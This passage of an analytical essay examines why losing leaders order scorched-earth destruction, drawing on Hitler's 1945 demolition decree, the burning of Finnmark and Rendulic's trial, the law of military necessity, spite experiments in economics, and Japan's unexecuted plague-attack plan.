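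Hitler's next decisions are harder to reconcile with punishment. On 29 March he demanded that Speer declare that the war was not yet lost, and gave him 24 hours to think about it. Speer promised his loyalty instead of answering, and on 30 March Hitler put him back in charge of demolishing industry. Hitler now allowed plants to be paralysed instead of destroyed wherever that would achieve the same purpose. Where a threatened plant could go on making arms, he required neither. The archive file on the changes contains handwritten corrections by both men.

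This amendment makes much more sense if the aim was to deny the Allies the use of German industry than if it was to ruin the Germans. Dawsey argues that Hitler had lost so much power that he had to accept insubordination. But only three days earlier Hitler had talked of replacing Speer with Karl Saur, a more obedient official in the same ministry, and he had recently had officers shot for failing to demolish a bridge. He could at least have refused to sign. He may have been fond of Speer or too tired to argue, but on paper he gave up the part of the order that did the most harm to Germans for the least military benefit.

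Hitler most likely wanted denial and no longer considered the harm it would do to the Germans. Volkogonov saw much the same indifference in Stalin's order to burn villages in 1941, although Stalin had a far better chance of winning. Hitler probably also felt contempt for the Germans and may have wanted them to be destroyed with him, but the evidence for this depends too heavily on Speer to treat it as the main motive. If he had given up all hope, however, even a little contempt would have been enough for him to give the same order.

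### Who obstructed the order

The decree lasted eleven days in its original form, too short a time for the Gauleiters to carry it out even if they had all wanted to. Those in the west agreed that it was impossible. On 27 March, after the Americans had unexpectedly reached the area around Würzburg, Goebbels wondered who was supposed to move the inhabitants or destroy the factories there. Orders from Berlin often did not reach the people who had to act on them, so some of what later looked like resistance was only the breakdown of the government.

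Speer did resist, and by his own account he had started before the decree. In February he stopped the production and supply of industrial explosives so that the mines would use up their stocks. After 19 March he had the remaining explosives in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, dropped down the mine shafts. He also supplied machine pistols for defending the most important plants against demolition squads. He admitted that this sounded exaggerated, but insisted that the miners would have fired on any Gauleiter who came near. Once Hitler had reinstated him, he reissued his old orders protecting industry and did not show them to Hitler, although he was supposed to.

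Speer had a good deal of help. A senior official in Bormann's own office held up the evacuation orders, and Speer persuaded local authorities to stop most of the evacuations. On 5 April he issued six orders, without authority, in the name of a general at the high command to save important railway lines. He told the court that after January 1945 one could carry out any reasonable measure against official policy, because sensible people were glad if somebody else would take responsibility. This suggests that many of the officials were not especially brave, but disagreed with the policy and needed an excuse not to follow it.

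Industrialists had an interest in keeping their plants, which would still be worth something after a surrender. Hitler and Goebbels both thought the industrialists had turned Speer against the policy. Goebbels agreed with Hitler that Germany should leave the enemy no war potential, but he had already protested against plans to blow up bridges and viaducts in Berlin, where he was Gauleiter. Speer had warned him that without them the city would quickly starve.

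The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by the National WWII Museum, saw the failure to carry out the decree as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was waning. Obstruction saved most of industry, but the demolition orders were carried out much more often against bridges. In mid-March Hitler had refused a request from Speer and General Heinz Guderian, the army's chief of staff, to limit the demolition of bridges. The orders to destroy them stayed in force after 30 March, and the executions made officers afraid to disobey. Around the end of March, the autobahn viaduct over the river Werra at Hannoversch Münden was blown up as the Americans approached. Soldiers could also see more point in destroying a bridge than a steelworks, because only the loss of the bridge would hold up tanks that same day.

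## How can the motive be told from the act?

Courts face a version of this question whenever they try a commander for burning towns or farms. The law lets an army deny many things to its enemy but forbids destruction that has no military purpose. A judge therefore has to decide whether the destruction had a military purpose, or at least whether the commander thought it did, but usually not whether the commander also hated the people who lived there.

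### The law of military necessity

Under article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army may not destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg, whose 1948 ruling is reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), read this as requiring "some reasonable connection" between the destruction and overcoming the enemy's forces. An army could wreck railways or anything else the enemy might use, and could even burn houses and churches if its operations required it. It could not destroy things as an end in itself, or make people suffer "for the sake of suffering alone". This is close to the distinction between denial and vindictive destruction.

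The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is stricter about occupied territory. Article 53 bars an occupying power from destroying public or private property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Under article 147, extensive destruction that military necessity does not justify is a grave breach if it is carried out "unlawfully and wantonly", and states must prosecute grave breaches. Wanton destruction can be reckless as well as malicious, so a commander's indifference to the inhabitants is not a defense.

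Article 54 of Additional Protocol I (1977) prohibits an army from destroying food, crops, livestock, drinking water supplies or irrigation works to deny civilians or the enemy their use as sustenance, "whatever the motive". An army may destroy food meant only for enemy soldiers. A state defending its national territory against invasion may also destroy civilian supplies in areas it still controls, if imperative military necessity requires it. If the protocol had existed in 1941, the Soviet government could have invoked this second exception for grain it burned as it retreated, but not for food stores in villages already behind German lines. An occupier cannot invoke it, because the territory is not its own.

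The idea that a country may ravage its own land but not another's is older than these treaties. Bothe (2018), in *How to “Ravage” a Country*, found that European military writers of the 17th and 18th centuries gradually restricted the practice to home territory. Their reasons were practical, since an army in enemy country could gain more from the inhabitants by taxing them than by burning their fields.

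As a result, the law restricts leaders less when they harm their own people than when they harm the enemy's. Article 23(g) covers only enemy property, so it did not apply to most of what Hitler ordered destroyed inside Germany in March 1945.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, classes both the wanton destruction described in article 147 of the Fourth Geneva Convention and the unnecessary destruction of enemy property that the Hague Regulations prohibit as war crimes. It also covers attacks that a commander knows will cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, if the damage is clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

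None of these treaties defines necessity very precisely. Panoc's *In war, how much environmental destruction is too much?* summarizes the political scientist Bronwyn Leebaw's objection that people have read the principle as permitting almost limitless destruction, so long as it serves what a commander sees as the needs of the war. Panoc adds that wantonness may become obvious only decades later, as with the American use of Agent Orange in Vietnam. But harm that appears later is poor evidence of motive. The Americans sprayed the forests to strip away the enemy's cover, and the birth defects that followed do not show that they had any other aim.

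### The burning of northern Norway

The leading case on military necessity arose from events in the far north of Norway in the fall of 1944. Finland, which had been fighting alongside Germany, made peace with the Soviet Union in September and told the Germans to leave. General Lothar Rendulic had to withdraw the German 20th Mountain Army through Norway, eventually along a single road, Highway 50. Soviet troops attacked on 7 October, followed the Germans across the Norwegian border and took the town of Kirkenes on 25 October.

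Rendulic's staff at first planned fairly limited demolitions. According to records published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, his chief of staff, Hermann Hölter, testified that the army meant to destroy roads, bridges, air bases, ports and unused housing. A Norwegian article, *Betraktninger til ”Bidrag til nordområdenes krigshistorie”*, adds that Hölter's orders spared inhabited houses even in areas that the army had partly evacuated. Josef Terboven, who governed occupied Norway for Hitler, wanted harsher measures and got them through a contact in Hitler's inner circle.

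On 28 October Alfred Jodl, the operations chief of the German high command, sent Rendulic a new order, printed in the International Military Tribunal's *Evidentiary Documents* (1945). He wrote that Hitler had accepted Terboven's proposals because the Norwegians had been unwilling to leave voluntarily. The army was to remove the entire population east of the Lyngen fjord by force and burn or destroy every home. Jodl argued that the Russians would otherwise use the houses, and people who knew the country, to follow the Germans in strength during the winter. He also expected guerrillas to give little trouble if they had nowhere to live. He wrote that sympathy for civilians was out of place and that Allied bombing had caused Germans a thousand times more misery. The remark about bombing sounds more like a grievance than a military reason.

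The Soviet offensive ended the next day, according to the Presidential Library's *Petsamo-Kirkenes Offensive of the Great Patriotic War began*. Soviet patrols reached the Tana River, in eastern Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, and last met German troops there on 6 November. General Arne Dahl, who commanded the Norwegian forces in the area, told the Nuremberg judges that his men reached the Tana about three weeks later and found no enemy. He thought the Soviets had no interest in taking a large army through Finnmark in the dark, with an average December temperature of about 14 degrees Fahrenheit, when the war would be decided elsewhere. He granted that the destruction was one of the obstacles to an advance, but thought the winter alone would have prevented it.

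The Germans kept destroying property anyway. Dahl found almost nothing standing west of the Tana. German troops had killed the cattle, sunk the fishing boats and dynamited the concrete foundations of houses they had already burned. They returned to some coastal villages two or three times to remove people who had stayed behind, and destroyed the huts these people had built to survive the winter. They raided the village of Kjøllefjord in late November and again in mid-December, and did not finish destroying the town of Hammerfest until January or February.

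NewsInEnglish.no's *Northern Norway's grief remembered* (2014) cites a Hammerfest museum's count of about 11,000 homes, 106 schools, 21 hospitals and 27 churches burned. Norsk Folkemuseum, Norway's museum of cultural history, puts the figures at 12,000 homes and 150 schools. Only the church survived in Honningsvåg, reportedly because the German officer in charge had enjoyed playing its organ. About 50,000 people were forced out and another 25,000 stayed in the burned areas, according to Bones in *Frigjøring og frihet* (Liberation and Freedom). Some of those who stayed lived in caves.

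Terboven's reasons were at least partly political. The return of Norway's government in exile from London would have ended both his administration and Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government. Rendulic testified that Hitler expected the exiles to land and settle in Finnmark if the Germans left it intact. Hölter likewise said that Hitler or the high command wanted to prevent any populated part of Norway from escaping German control. This was a kind of denial, intended to keep a population from a rival government.

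### Rendulic's acquittal

In February 1948 the American tribunal acquitted Rendulic of devastating Finnmark. It convicted him of other crimes, mainly in the Balkans, and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might not have been militarily necessary, but they considered themselves obliged to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic. Transfers to Germany had taken his four best mountain divisions, about half of his army's strength. He faced excellent troops who could come by several land routes or from the sea, and darkness and cold made air reconnaissance almost impossible. German gun positions and foxholes showed that German forces had expected an attack. The judges concluded that Rendulic could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, and that it was therefore not a crime even if he was mistaken.

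Sixteen months earlier, the International Military Tribunal (1946), which tried the leading Nazis, had held the same order against Jodl. He said he had opposed it and only passed on Hitler's wishes. The judges rejected obedience as a defense and did not discuss whether the burning had been necessary. They convicted Jodl on all four counts, so it is hard to know how much Finnmark mattered to them.

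The "Rendulic rule", as lawyers now call it, requires a court to judge a battlefield decision on the information the commander had at the time. It protects commanders from being punished for bad luck. If two generals with the same information each blew up a bridge, and the enemy came to only one of the bridges, it would be unfair to convict only the general whose bridge the enemy never reached.

An obvious objection is that this rewards mistaken fear. The more dangerous a commander believes the enemy to be, the more the commander may burn, so one who never sends out a patrol could end up with more freedom than one who checks. Nobuo Hayashi, a scholar of the law of war, gives the modern answer in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). The mistake must be reasonable as well as honest, and a commander who neglects to check the available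 information is not acting reasonably. Hayashi wants the International Criminal Court to apply the same standard to mistakes of fact, so that deliberate ignorance is no excuse. This answers much of the objection, though it is still hard to say how frightened a reasonable general ought to be.

The Rendulic rule may be sound, but Rendulic probably should not have benefited from it, because he may not have made an honest mistake. The historians whose work Hayashi summarizes found that he thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region or the removal of everybody in it. By late November he increasingly doubted that the Soviets would invade from the east, although he still had other threats to worry about. In May 1947 he admitted to Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not seem necessary and could partly have been avoided, but the prosecutors never gave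 the tribunal the report of this interrogation. They also failed to ask why he had not adjusted the destruction to the threat in each place.

Hölter's answers to the prosecutor made things worse, if anything. He said the army had always known that total destruction was the safest course, but had at first held back out of consideration for the Norwegians. The prosecutor replied that a measure you can give up for humane reasons is not a military necessity. Hölter answered that not every military necessity has to be carried out. He was confusing what is useful with what is necessary. Burning one more village nearly always makes things slightly harder for an enemy, and if that made it necessary, article 23(g) would forbid very little.

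### Six tests

Legal tests can show that an act was unnecessary, but an unnecessary act may be due to fear, indifference or obedience as well as spite. The decision rule given earlier, Δp·V + s·h > c, suggests other evidence of motive to look for.

**Is the outcome still open?** If the leader believes the war is lost, Δp is zero and denial cannot explain the destruction. But the outcome in question may be local, since saving an army can matter a good deal to its commander even if the country is beaten. In February 1945, with Soviet armies deep inside Germany, Hölter still considered demolitions in Finnmark a military necessity. He told the court that an army commander has to fight the war in his own area.

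One clue to the motive is whether the target is useful in the war. Destroying a bridge can raise Δp, while destroying an archive hardly can. Another clue is how long the damage lasts, because the loss of fruit in ten years' time will not stop an enemy who needs hay this month. The military writers Bothe studied distinguished between destroying forage or a harvest, which did short-term damage, and cutting down trees, which did lasting damage and which they thought undesirable.

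**Did the leader refuse a cheaper or reversible means?** Suppose that there is a mild option A and a harsh option B. The leader prefers B only if

(Δp_B − Δp_A)·V + s·(h_B − h_A) > c_B − c_A

If A would stop the enemy from using a factory for the rest of the war, the first term is zero. A leader who still insists on B, as Hitler did when he rejected paralysis, must either want the extra harm or count the extra loss as nothing. The test can mislead when time is short, because removing machinery takes skilled workers and trucks, so B may be easier.

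One sign of the motive is whether the destruction stops when the threat passes. Someone destroying things to keep them from an enemy should stop once the enemy gives up the pursuit, or at least once they hear of it, while someone who wants to do harm has no reason to stop. In 1941, the Soviet secret police planted explosives under Moscow but left them unexploded because the Germans never arrived.

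**Who bears the loss?** When the destroyer's own loss, c, is small, as Napoleon's was at the Kremlin, a weak motive of any kind is enough. This test is therefore a better guide to how strong a motive is than to what kind it is.

**Did somebody plan it beforehand?** A plan is evidence of motive mainly because of its contents. Bothe shows that French leaders had been discussing the demolition of towns in the upper Rhine region since October 1688, because they wanted German troops to find neither food nor forage there. In February 1689 a French official threatened to burn the county of Baden-Baden, in the same region, because it had delivered only 600 of the 20,000 rations of forage he had demanded. The demands for forage were probably also meant to keep it from German troops. Knowing the plan makes the threatened burning look less like punishment for the shortfall and more like denial.

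These tests give a mixed result for Finnmark. The wrecked bridges and ports fit denial, and so do many of the burned houses, since shelter is a military asset in an arctic winter. Rendulic testified that Hammerfest could have housed a regiment or even a division after a landing. Dynamiting the foundations of houses that had already burned fits denial much less well, as do the December raids, which came long after the Soviets had stopped. The army also probably didn't choose the evacuation freely, since it regarded it as a burden on its retreat. Terboven's political aims and a general indifference to Norwegians explain most of the excess. There is little sign that anyone ordered it mainly to make Norwegians suffer.

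### Northern France, Kuwait and Kherson

In February and March 1917 the German army withdrew to a new fortified position in northern France, which the Allies called the Hindenburg Line. Over about five weeks, in an operation code-named Alberich, German engineers blew up roads, railways, bridges and houses in the area they were leaving, spoiled wells and cut down fruit trees. The army deported more than 100,000 inhabitants, many of them to work, and left others in a few places it spared, such as Noyon.

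Most of this was denial. The war was undecided, and the United States had not yet entered it. The withdrawal shortened the German front and freed around 13 divisions, and the ruined ground slowed the Allies and upset French plans for a spring offensive. The army had planned the demolitions carefully. The felled trees are the hardest part to explain as denial, because cutting down a few beside a road might block it or clear a field of fire, but this does not explain cutting down whole orchards. At the end of March the Germans also blew up the great medieval keep at Coucy, using some 28 tons of explosives. As in Norway, a senior officer who wanted the retreat to succeed thought the destruction went further than it required. He was Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the army group, and he considered resigning. Spite may account for the excess, or engineers with orders to leave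 nothing useful may just have been thorough.

Iraq's motives for burning Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 were more mixed. Iraqi troops had mined the wells months earlier, and Saddam Hussein had threatened to destroy them if attacked, so the mining began as a deterrent. The troops set fire to more than 600 wells, most of them in late February, around the start of the American-led coalition's ground offensive. The smoke gave them some cover from aircraft. But the coalition did not need Kuwaiti crude to win, and firefighters did not put out the last fire until November, more than eight months after the fighting stopped. Saddam could also expect a commercial benefit from crippling a competitor, particularly as he was losing Kuwait but not Iraq. Before the invasion, Iraq had accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and driving down the price. He had many reasons for revenge as well. Iraq later had to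 pay Kuwait's state oil company about $14.7 billion for the fires, but he may not have expected that.

In November 2022 Russian forces gave up the Ukrainian city of Kherson and retreated across the Dnieper. They blew up the Antonivsky Bridge, which made it much harder for the Ukrainian army to follow. Ukrainian officials found that the Russians had also destroyed energy facilities, leaving the city without electricity, running water or heating as winter began. Human Rights Watch documented the systematic looting of the city's art museum and other cultural institutions.

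Destroying the bridge was clearly denial. Wrecking the energy facilities may also have had a military reason, since a city without power is a worse base for an army, but civilians needed the facilities far more than an army did. Russia had declared Kherson part of its own territory only six weeks earlier, and a government that expected to return soon would have had some reason to disable the equipment instead of destroying it. Russia also could not rely on the exception in article 54 for a state's own territory, because annexing Kherson did not legally make it Russian.

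Russian attacks on Kherson continued after the retreat. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians on the Ukrainian side of the river, and that these attacks were crimes against humanity, including murder and forcible transfer of the population. Killing people so that others will leave is coercion, even if the killers also hate them. Because the findings concern later conduct, they are only indirect evidence of why Russian troops wrecked the city's power supply in November 2022.

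### Where the tests fail

Small amounts of spite are almost impossible to detect. As in the earlier example of the port, a slight dislike of the inhabitants can lead a general to destroy something when the military benefit alone would not quite justify it, and the general can still describe that benefit honestly. The best chance of detecting the spite would be to find an equally useful target that the same general spared in a place whose people the general liked, but historians seldom find such a match.

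When we apply the tests, we also assume that we are looking for one person's motive. In Finnmark, Terboven made the proposal, Hitler approved it, Jodl supplied the military argument and Rendulic carried it out after trying to keep to the milder plan. Jodl warned Rendulic that this time he had better obey. Hölter said the army had gone through with it "just because it was an order". Asking what each person added is more useful. Comparing the army's plan of early October with the order of 28 October shows fairly well what Terboven and Hitler added. The surviving church at Honningsvåg shows that even a local officer could make exceptions.

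Self-deception is the hardest problem, because the first test depends on what the leader believes. Some leaders may keep hoping for a reversal because it gives them a respectable reason to destroy what they already want to destroy. A court can avoid this problem by asking whether the belief was reasonable, but an unreasonable belief may still be the real motive.

The leader's other decisions at the time can help show the motive. Sending scarce reserves to the front, as Hitler did in late March 1945, suggests that the leader still hopes to win, while preparing an escape or moving money abroad suggests that the leader has stopped believing in victory. But a frightened leader may do both in the same week, so this evidence can be inconclusive.

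## How strong is the wish to harm an enemy when nothing is gained?

In war, spite is usually hard to separate from military reasons, but economists can study it without them. Since the late 1990s they have run experiments in which people can destroy a stranger's money for no gain, often by giving up some of their own. The sums are small and many participants are students, so the results are weak evidence about rulers. But they give some idea of how common spite is, and of how often envy or fear can be mistaken for it.

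### Envy and undeserved money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports one of the first of these experiments, which took place at Warwick University in 1998. The 116 participants, mostly students, sat behind screens in groups of four and placed bets to earn money. Two people in each group got larger stakes and a cash gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These two ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Everyone could then "eliminate" other people's money by paying 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

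Most participants (62.5 percent) paid to destroy someone else's money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. People were about as likely to do this when destroying a pound cost 25 pence as when it cost 2 pence, but at the highest price they destroyed less, a little over £3 each instead of about £5.60.

Much of this was probably envy or a sense of unfairness. The unlucky players mostly targeted the richest person in the group. They destroyed roughly one more pound for every extra pound someone had received as a gift, but were much more tolerant of money won by betting. A leader who believes the enemy won by treachery or sheer numbers may have a similar grievance.

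The favored players had less to be envious of, but many of them destroyed money too. One wrote afterwards that they had expected the others to attack and so decided to fry "them first". Everybody decided at the same time, so Zizzo and Oswald could not cleanly separate envy from this kind of advance retaliation. Zizzo later ran a version in which people could destroy others' money without risking their own. In that version, people destroyed less and paid more attention to the price, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of this literature (Jeon and Mago, 2026).

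### Harm without provocation

Envy is a poor explanation for destroying another player's money when both players can expect to earn the same. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports an experiment of this kind, the joy-of-destruction game, with 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students rated magazine advertisements for pay, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of an unseen partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. When the partner could see exactly what they had done, students destroyed money in only 8.5 percent of decisions, and their victims retaliated at once. In the other version, a random draw also wiped out part of everyone's earnings, so the partner usually could not tell how much of the loss was deliberate, and students destroyed money in 39.4 percent of decisions.

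In the rule given earlier, c was zero, and the random losses made it hard to identify the culprit. Any s above zero was therefore enough to motivate harm, so the result is evidence that mild spite is common, but not that spite is strong. The students also played in fixed pairs, so the experiment has only 20 independent observations, one for each pair.

Destruction jumped in the final round of both versions of the game. Abbink and Sadrieh compare this to the way cooperation breaks down at the end of other games, but in those games people gain by cheating, and here they gained nothing. The simplest explanation is that the partner could no longer retaliate. A leader who expects to die with the regime also has no retaliation to fear.

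People destroy less when they have to pay for it, but they do not stop. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a single round in which destroying five units of a partner's money cost one unit, a price worth paying only for somebody with an s above 0.2. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8 percent paid it when random losses could hide what they had done, and 10 percent when they could not. But 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money in the hidden version expected their partner to do the same to them. Excluding them leaves about 11 percent of all participants in that version who harmed somebody they did not expect to harm them.

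Other experiments removed the fear of attack altogether, with mixed results. In a game by Abbink and de Haan (2014), players could pay to wipe out a partner's accumulated earnings and disable the partner for the rest of the game. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found that about half of the players struck first when either could, compared with 4 percent when only one could. Most players who had chosen to strike preferred a shield once the experimenters offered one. In two other one-sided games that Jeon and Mago describe, however, 11 and 15.5 percent of people still destroyed a stranger's money. The one-sided games are a better guide to defeated leaders, who usually can't save themselves by striking first.

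*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people, most of them in Slovakia. In the first main experiment, 795 students each had €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a stranger's money. Asked what they would do if the stranger destroyed none of their money, 4 percent of those deciding alone chose to destroy the stranger's. When 4,243 Slovak adults could pay 20 cents to destroy €1, the figure was 13 percent.

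Bauer and colleagues suspected that the game made people think of conflict, since participants could only do harm or do nothing. In 2022 they gave another sample of adults a third choice, which was to pay 20 cents to give the stranger an extra euro. Only 3.3 percent of those deciding alone chose harm, while 14.7 percent chose to help. The stranger in this version was also completely passive, so the extra choice may not account for the whole drop in harm. The result is still a good reason to distrust the higher figures from games in which people can only destroy.

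In the earlier example, a leader who knew the war was lost but still cared about the home side needed an s above 0.3 to wreck the port. In the fairest version of the Slovak game, only about one adult in 30 had an s above 0.2. This figure can't be applied directly to war. Someone who gives up 20 cents on a whim would not necessarily give up a port, but a leader may have spent years hating the enemy, whereas the Slovak players knew nothing about the strangers they were harming.

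The students in Slovakia could also destroy a donation to their own university, and at most 2 percent did. This weakly suggests that people are more reluctant to harm their own side than to harm a stranger, at least when they have no grudge against their own side.

### Acting in groups and under orders

People are more willing to do unprovoked harm when they can share the blame. Bauer and colleagues put some participants into anonymous groups of three and randomly picked one member's choice to count for the whole group. Among the students, the share choosing unprovoked harm rose from 4 to 13 percent. Among adults, it rose from 13 to 21 percent in the standard game and from 3.3 to 5.2 percent in the version with an option to help.

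Discussion had the opposite effect. When three students had to talk face to face and agree on a decision, only 2 percent of the groups chose harm. Of the few groups in which a majority had privately wanted to destroy the money, 89 percent left it alone. The students always made the joint decision last, so some may have changed their minds by then. But people seem to find it awkward to argue openly for pointless harm.

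If this carries over to governments, a leader would find it harder to get a vindictive order through a cabinet that debated it than through a long chain of officials who could each blame someone else. The order to burn Finnmark went through such a chain. People also destroy more when someone in authority presses them to, according to *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, a pair of meta-analyses by Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025).

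### Retaliation and the experience of war

The larger of the two meta-analyses covers 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people destroyed somebody else's money in about 30 percent of the cases in which they could, and destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum amount. But this average combines very different games. The rate was 60 percent in vendetta games, where two players take turns stealing from each other at a loss to themselves, and 14 percent in games where people can first cooperate and then punish each other.

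Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals favor studies with more destruction. They also found about 15 percentage points more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories, so laboratory results may understate how spiteful people are. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed more when they played only once, which again suggests that the prospect of retaliation restrains them.

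Inequality mattered less than the Warwick experiment might suggest. The appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gives a destruction rate of 22 percent for money-burning games, in which some players are often richer than others, and 33 percent for joy-of-destruction games, in which players start out equal. If envy were the main cause, the rate should be higher in the money-burning games. But the games also differ in price and secrecy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inequality. The evidence on fairness is stronger. Across both types of game combined, people destroyed money about 9 percentage points less often when everyone had obtained their earnings by a fair procedure.

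Retaliation can have a purpose, such as teaching the offender a lesson. To separate this motive from revenge, Crockett and colleagues (2014) let people punish a selfish partner either openly or without the partner ever knowing. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports that people punished more when the partner would find out, but that many also paid to punish in secret, when it could not teach anyone a lesson. This experiment is closer to vindictive destruction than the joy-of-destruction game is, because a leader who wants revenge usually believes the enemy has done something to deserve it.

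Experience of war seems to make people more destructive, though not in every case. Chuah and colleagues (2019) ran joy-of-destruction games in Indonesia with Acehnese and Javanese participants after the civil conflict in Aceh. People who had lived through the conflict destroyed more, especially when the other player came from the other ethnic group. Zeitzoff (2014) let people in two southern Israeli towns pay to destroy the income of a partner who had punished them. Making people angry increased the destruction in Ofakim, which had seen less rocket fire, but reduced it in heavily shelled Sderot. Even so, people who had personally experienced more violence destroyed more. Exposure to war wasn't randomly assigned in either study, so the people who lived through the fighting may have been different to begin with.

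Losing alone does not seem to produce a special hatred of winners. Jauernig and colleagues (2016) had people compete before playing a joy-of-destruction game. According to Jeon and Mago, losers destroyed no more of the winners' money than other winners did, but winners were harsher to losers than losers were to each other. Losing a laboratory contest is much milder than losing a war.

The closest laboratory parallel to scorched earth is a game in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues. Players divide their effort between producing things and trying to seize what the other has produced, and a defeated player can destroy resources. When players met only once, the option to destroy could lead them to put less effort into seizing and leave them better off overall, presumably because a victor gains less if the loser destroys resources. The expectation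 that losers will destroy things may therefore discourage attacks, even if a loser gains nothing by doing so after a defeat.

### Public support for revenge

Surveys about war involve much larger stakes, although respondents do not face the consequences. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and the resulting ground war had stalled. The United States could fight on and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering. About 60 percent said they would approve of the bombing even if it killed two million civilians.

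In Sagan and Valentino's survey, the bombing would save American soldiers, so approving of it does not prove a wish for revenge. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favor the bombing, which suggests that some people also wanted to punish the Iranians. To isolate revenge, a survey would have to describe retaliation that could no longer save anybody, much as Crockett's secret punishment could not teach anybody a lesson.

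The Iraq war of 2003 is a slightly closer case. Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka found, in *Revenge in US Public Support for War against Iraq* (2017), that Americans who more strongly wanted revenge for the attacks of 11 September 2001 were more likely to support the war. Iraq had not carried out those attacks, but many Americans believed that it was involved and might help with another, so they could have wanted safety as well as revenge. Wanting revenge may also have made it easier to believe that Iraq was dangerous.

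### Attacks on civilians by losing sides

Governments have often attacked civilians when a war was going badly. *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), by the political scientist Alexander Downes, uses statistics and detailed cases to study wars between states from 1816 to 2003. It found that states were much more likely to target civilians in long wars of attrition and when they wanted to annex land where people they regarded as hostile lived. Downes argues that states in wars of attrition become desperate to win, or at least to save their own soldiers' lives, and attack civilians because they think it will help.

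A state can be desperate in this sense without losing the war. One of Downes's cases is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, a war Britain won. A statistical comparison of whole wars cannot separate desperation from hatred, since a long and bloody war produces both. The detailed cases are more useful because they draw on what leaders said at the time, though leaders have good reason to describe revenge as strategy.

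In *Battle Losses and Rebel Violence* (2007), Lisa Hultman looked at shorter periods, using monthly data on civil wars from 2002 to 2004. She found that rebels killed more civilians when they were doing badly in battle against the government. She argued that rebels who cannot win on the battlefield kill civilians to make the war more damaging for the government, which would be coercion.

The monthly pattern fits other explanations just as well. Rebels who have lost friends may want revenge, and a group that has lost its officers may lose control of its men. Details of the violence, including where it happens, could help tell these explanations apart. Rebels trying to coerce the government would probably attack people it cares about and make demands, while vengeful rebels would attack whoever they blamed for their losses. If discipline had broken down, the killing should be worst in the units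 that had lost their commanders, and much of it should accompany theft.

In *From Loss to Looting?* (2014), Reed Wood tested another explanation, that rebels attack civilians to replace what they have lost. He studied the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, and then a larger set of African insurgencies since the Cold War. Attacks on civilians rose soon after heavy losses, as Hultman would predict, but the size of the effect depended on how the rebels financed themselves and whether they held territory. This is some evidence against revenge as the main motive, because there is no obvious reason for a group's source of money to affect how much it hates people, though it could affect whether the group can afford to act on that hatred.

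In *Rivalry and Revenge* (2010), Laia Balcells found stronger evidence of revenge in the Spanish Civil War by comparing killings in 1,062 towns and villages in Catalonia. The left had held the region for most of the war, and its supporters had killed many people behind the lines. When Franco's Nationalists took over, they executed more people in places where the left had killed more. Neither coercion nor a breakdown of discipline explains this well, since the war was nearly over and the Nationalists were firmly in control. But as the winning side, they had time, courts and local informers to help them find the people they wanted to punish, which a defeated army usually lacks.

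## What did losing leaders do with weapons they could not control?

A defeated army may lack the time to track down the people it hates, but with poison gas or plague it does not need to find them. But gas can drift back with the wind, and an epidemic can reach anybody, including the side that started it. Japan and Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991 all had chemical or biological weapons while they were losing, and all three seem not to have used them against the enemy that was beating them. What these cases imply about a leader with nothing left to lose depends on whether each leader thought the war was lost, whether retaliation could still hurt, and whether anybody could have blocked an order to use the weapons.

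### The Japanese plague plan

In December 1944 the Japanese Naval General Staff proposed a biological attack on the west coast of the United States. The staff worked with Shirō Ishii, an army surgeon who ran Unit 731, the army's biological warfare unit in occupied Manchuria. *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night* (Cox, 2021) describes the plan they finished in late March 1945. Five large submarines would each carry three small aircraft across the Pacific, and the pilots would fly one-way missions to drop plague-infected fleas on cities, starting with San Diego. The planners chose 22 September for the attack, but Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

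General Yoshijirō Umezu, the chief of the Army General Staff, had vetoed the plan soon after it was finished. He is supposed to have said that germ warfare would turn a war between Japan and America into "an endless battle of humanity against bacteria", and that the world would scorn Japan for it. If he did say this, he rejected the weapon partly because nobody could have stopped it once it was released, and he is the closest historical parallel to a leader who refuses to release an uncontrollable AI.

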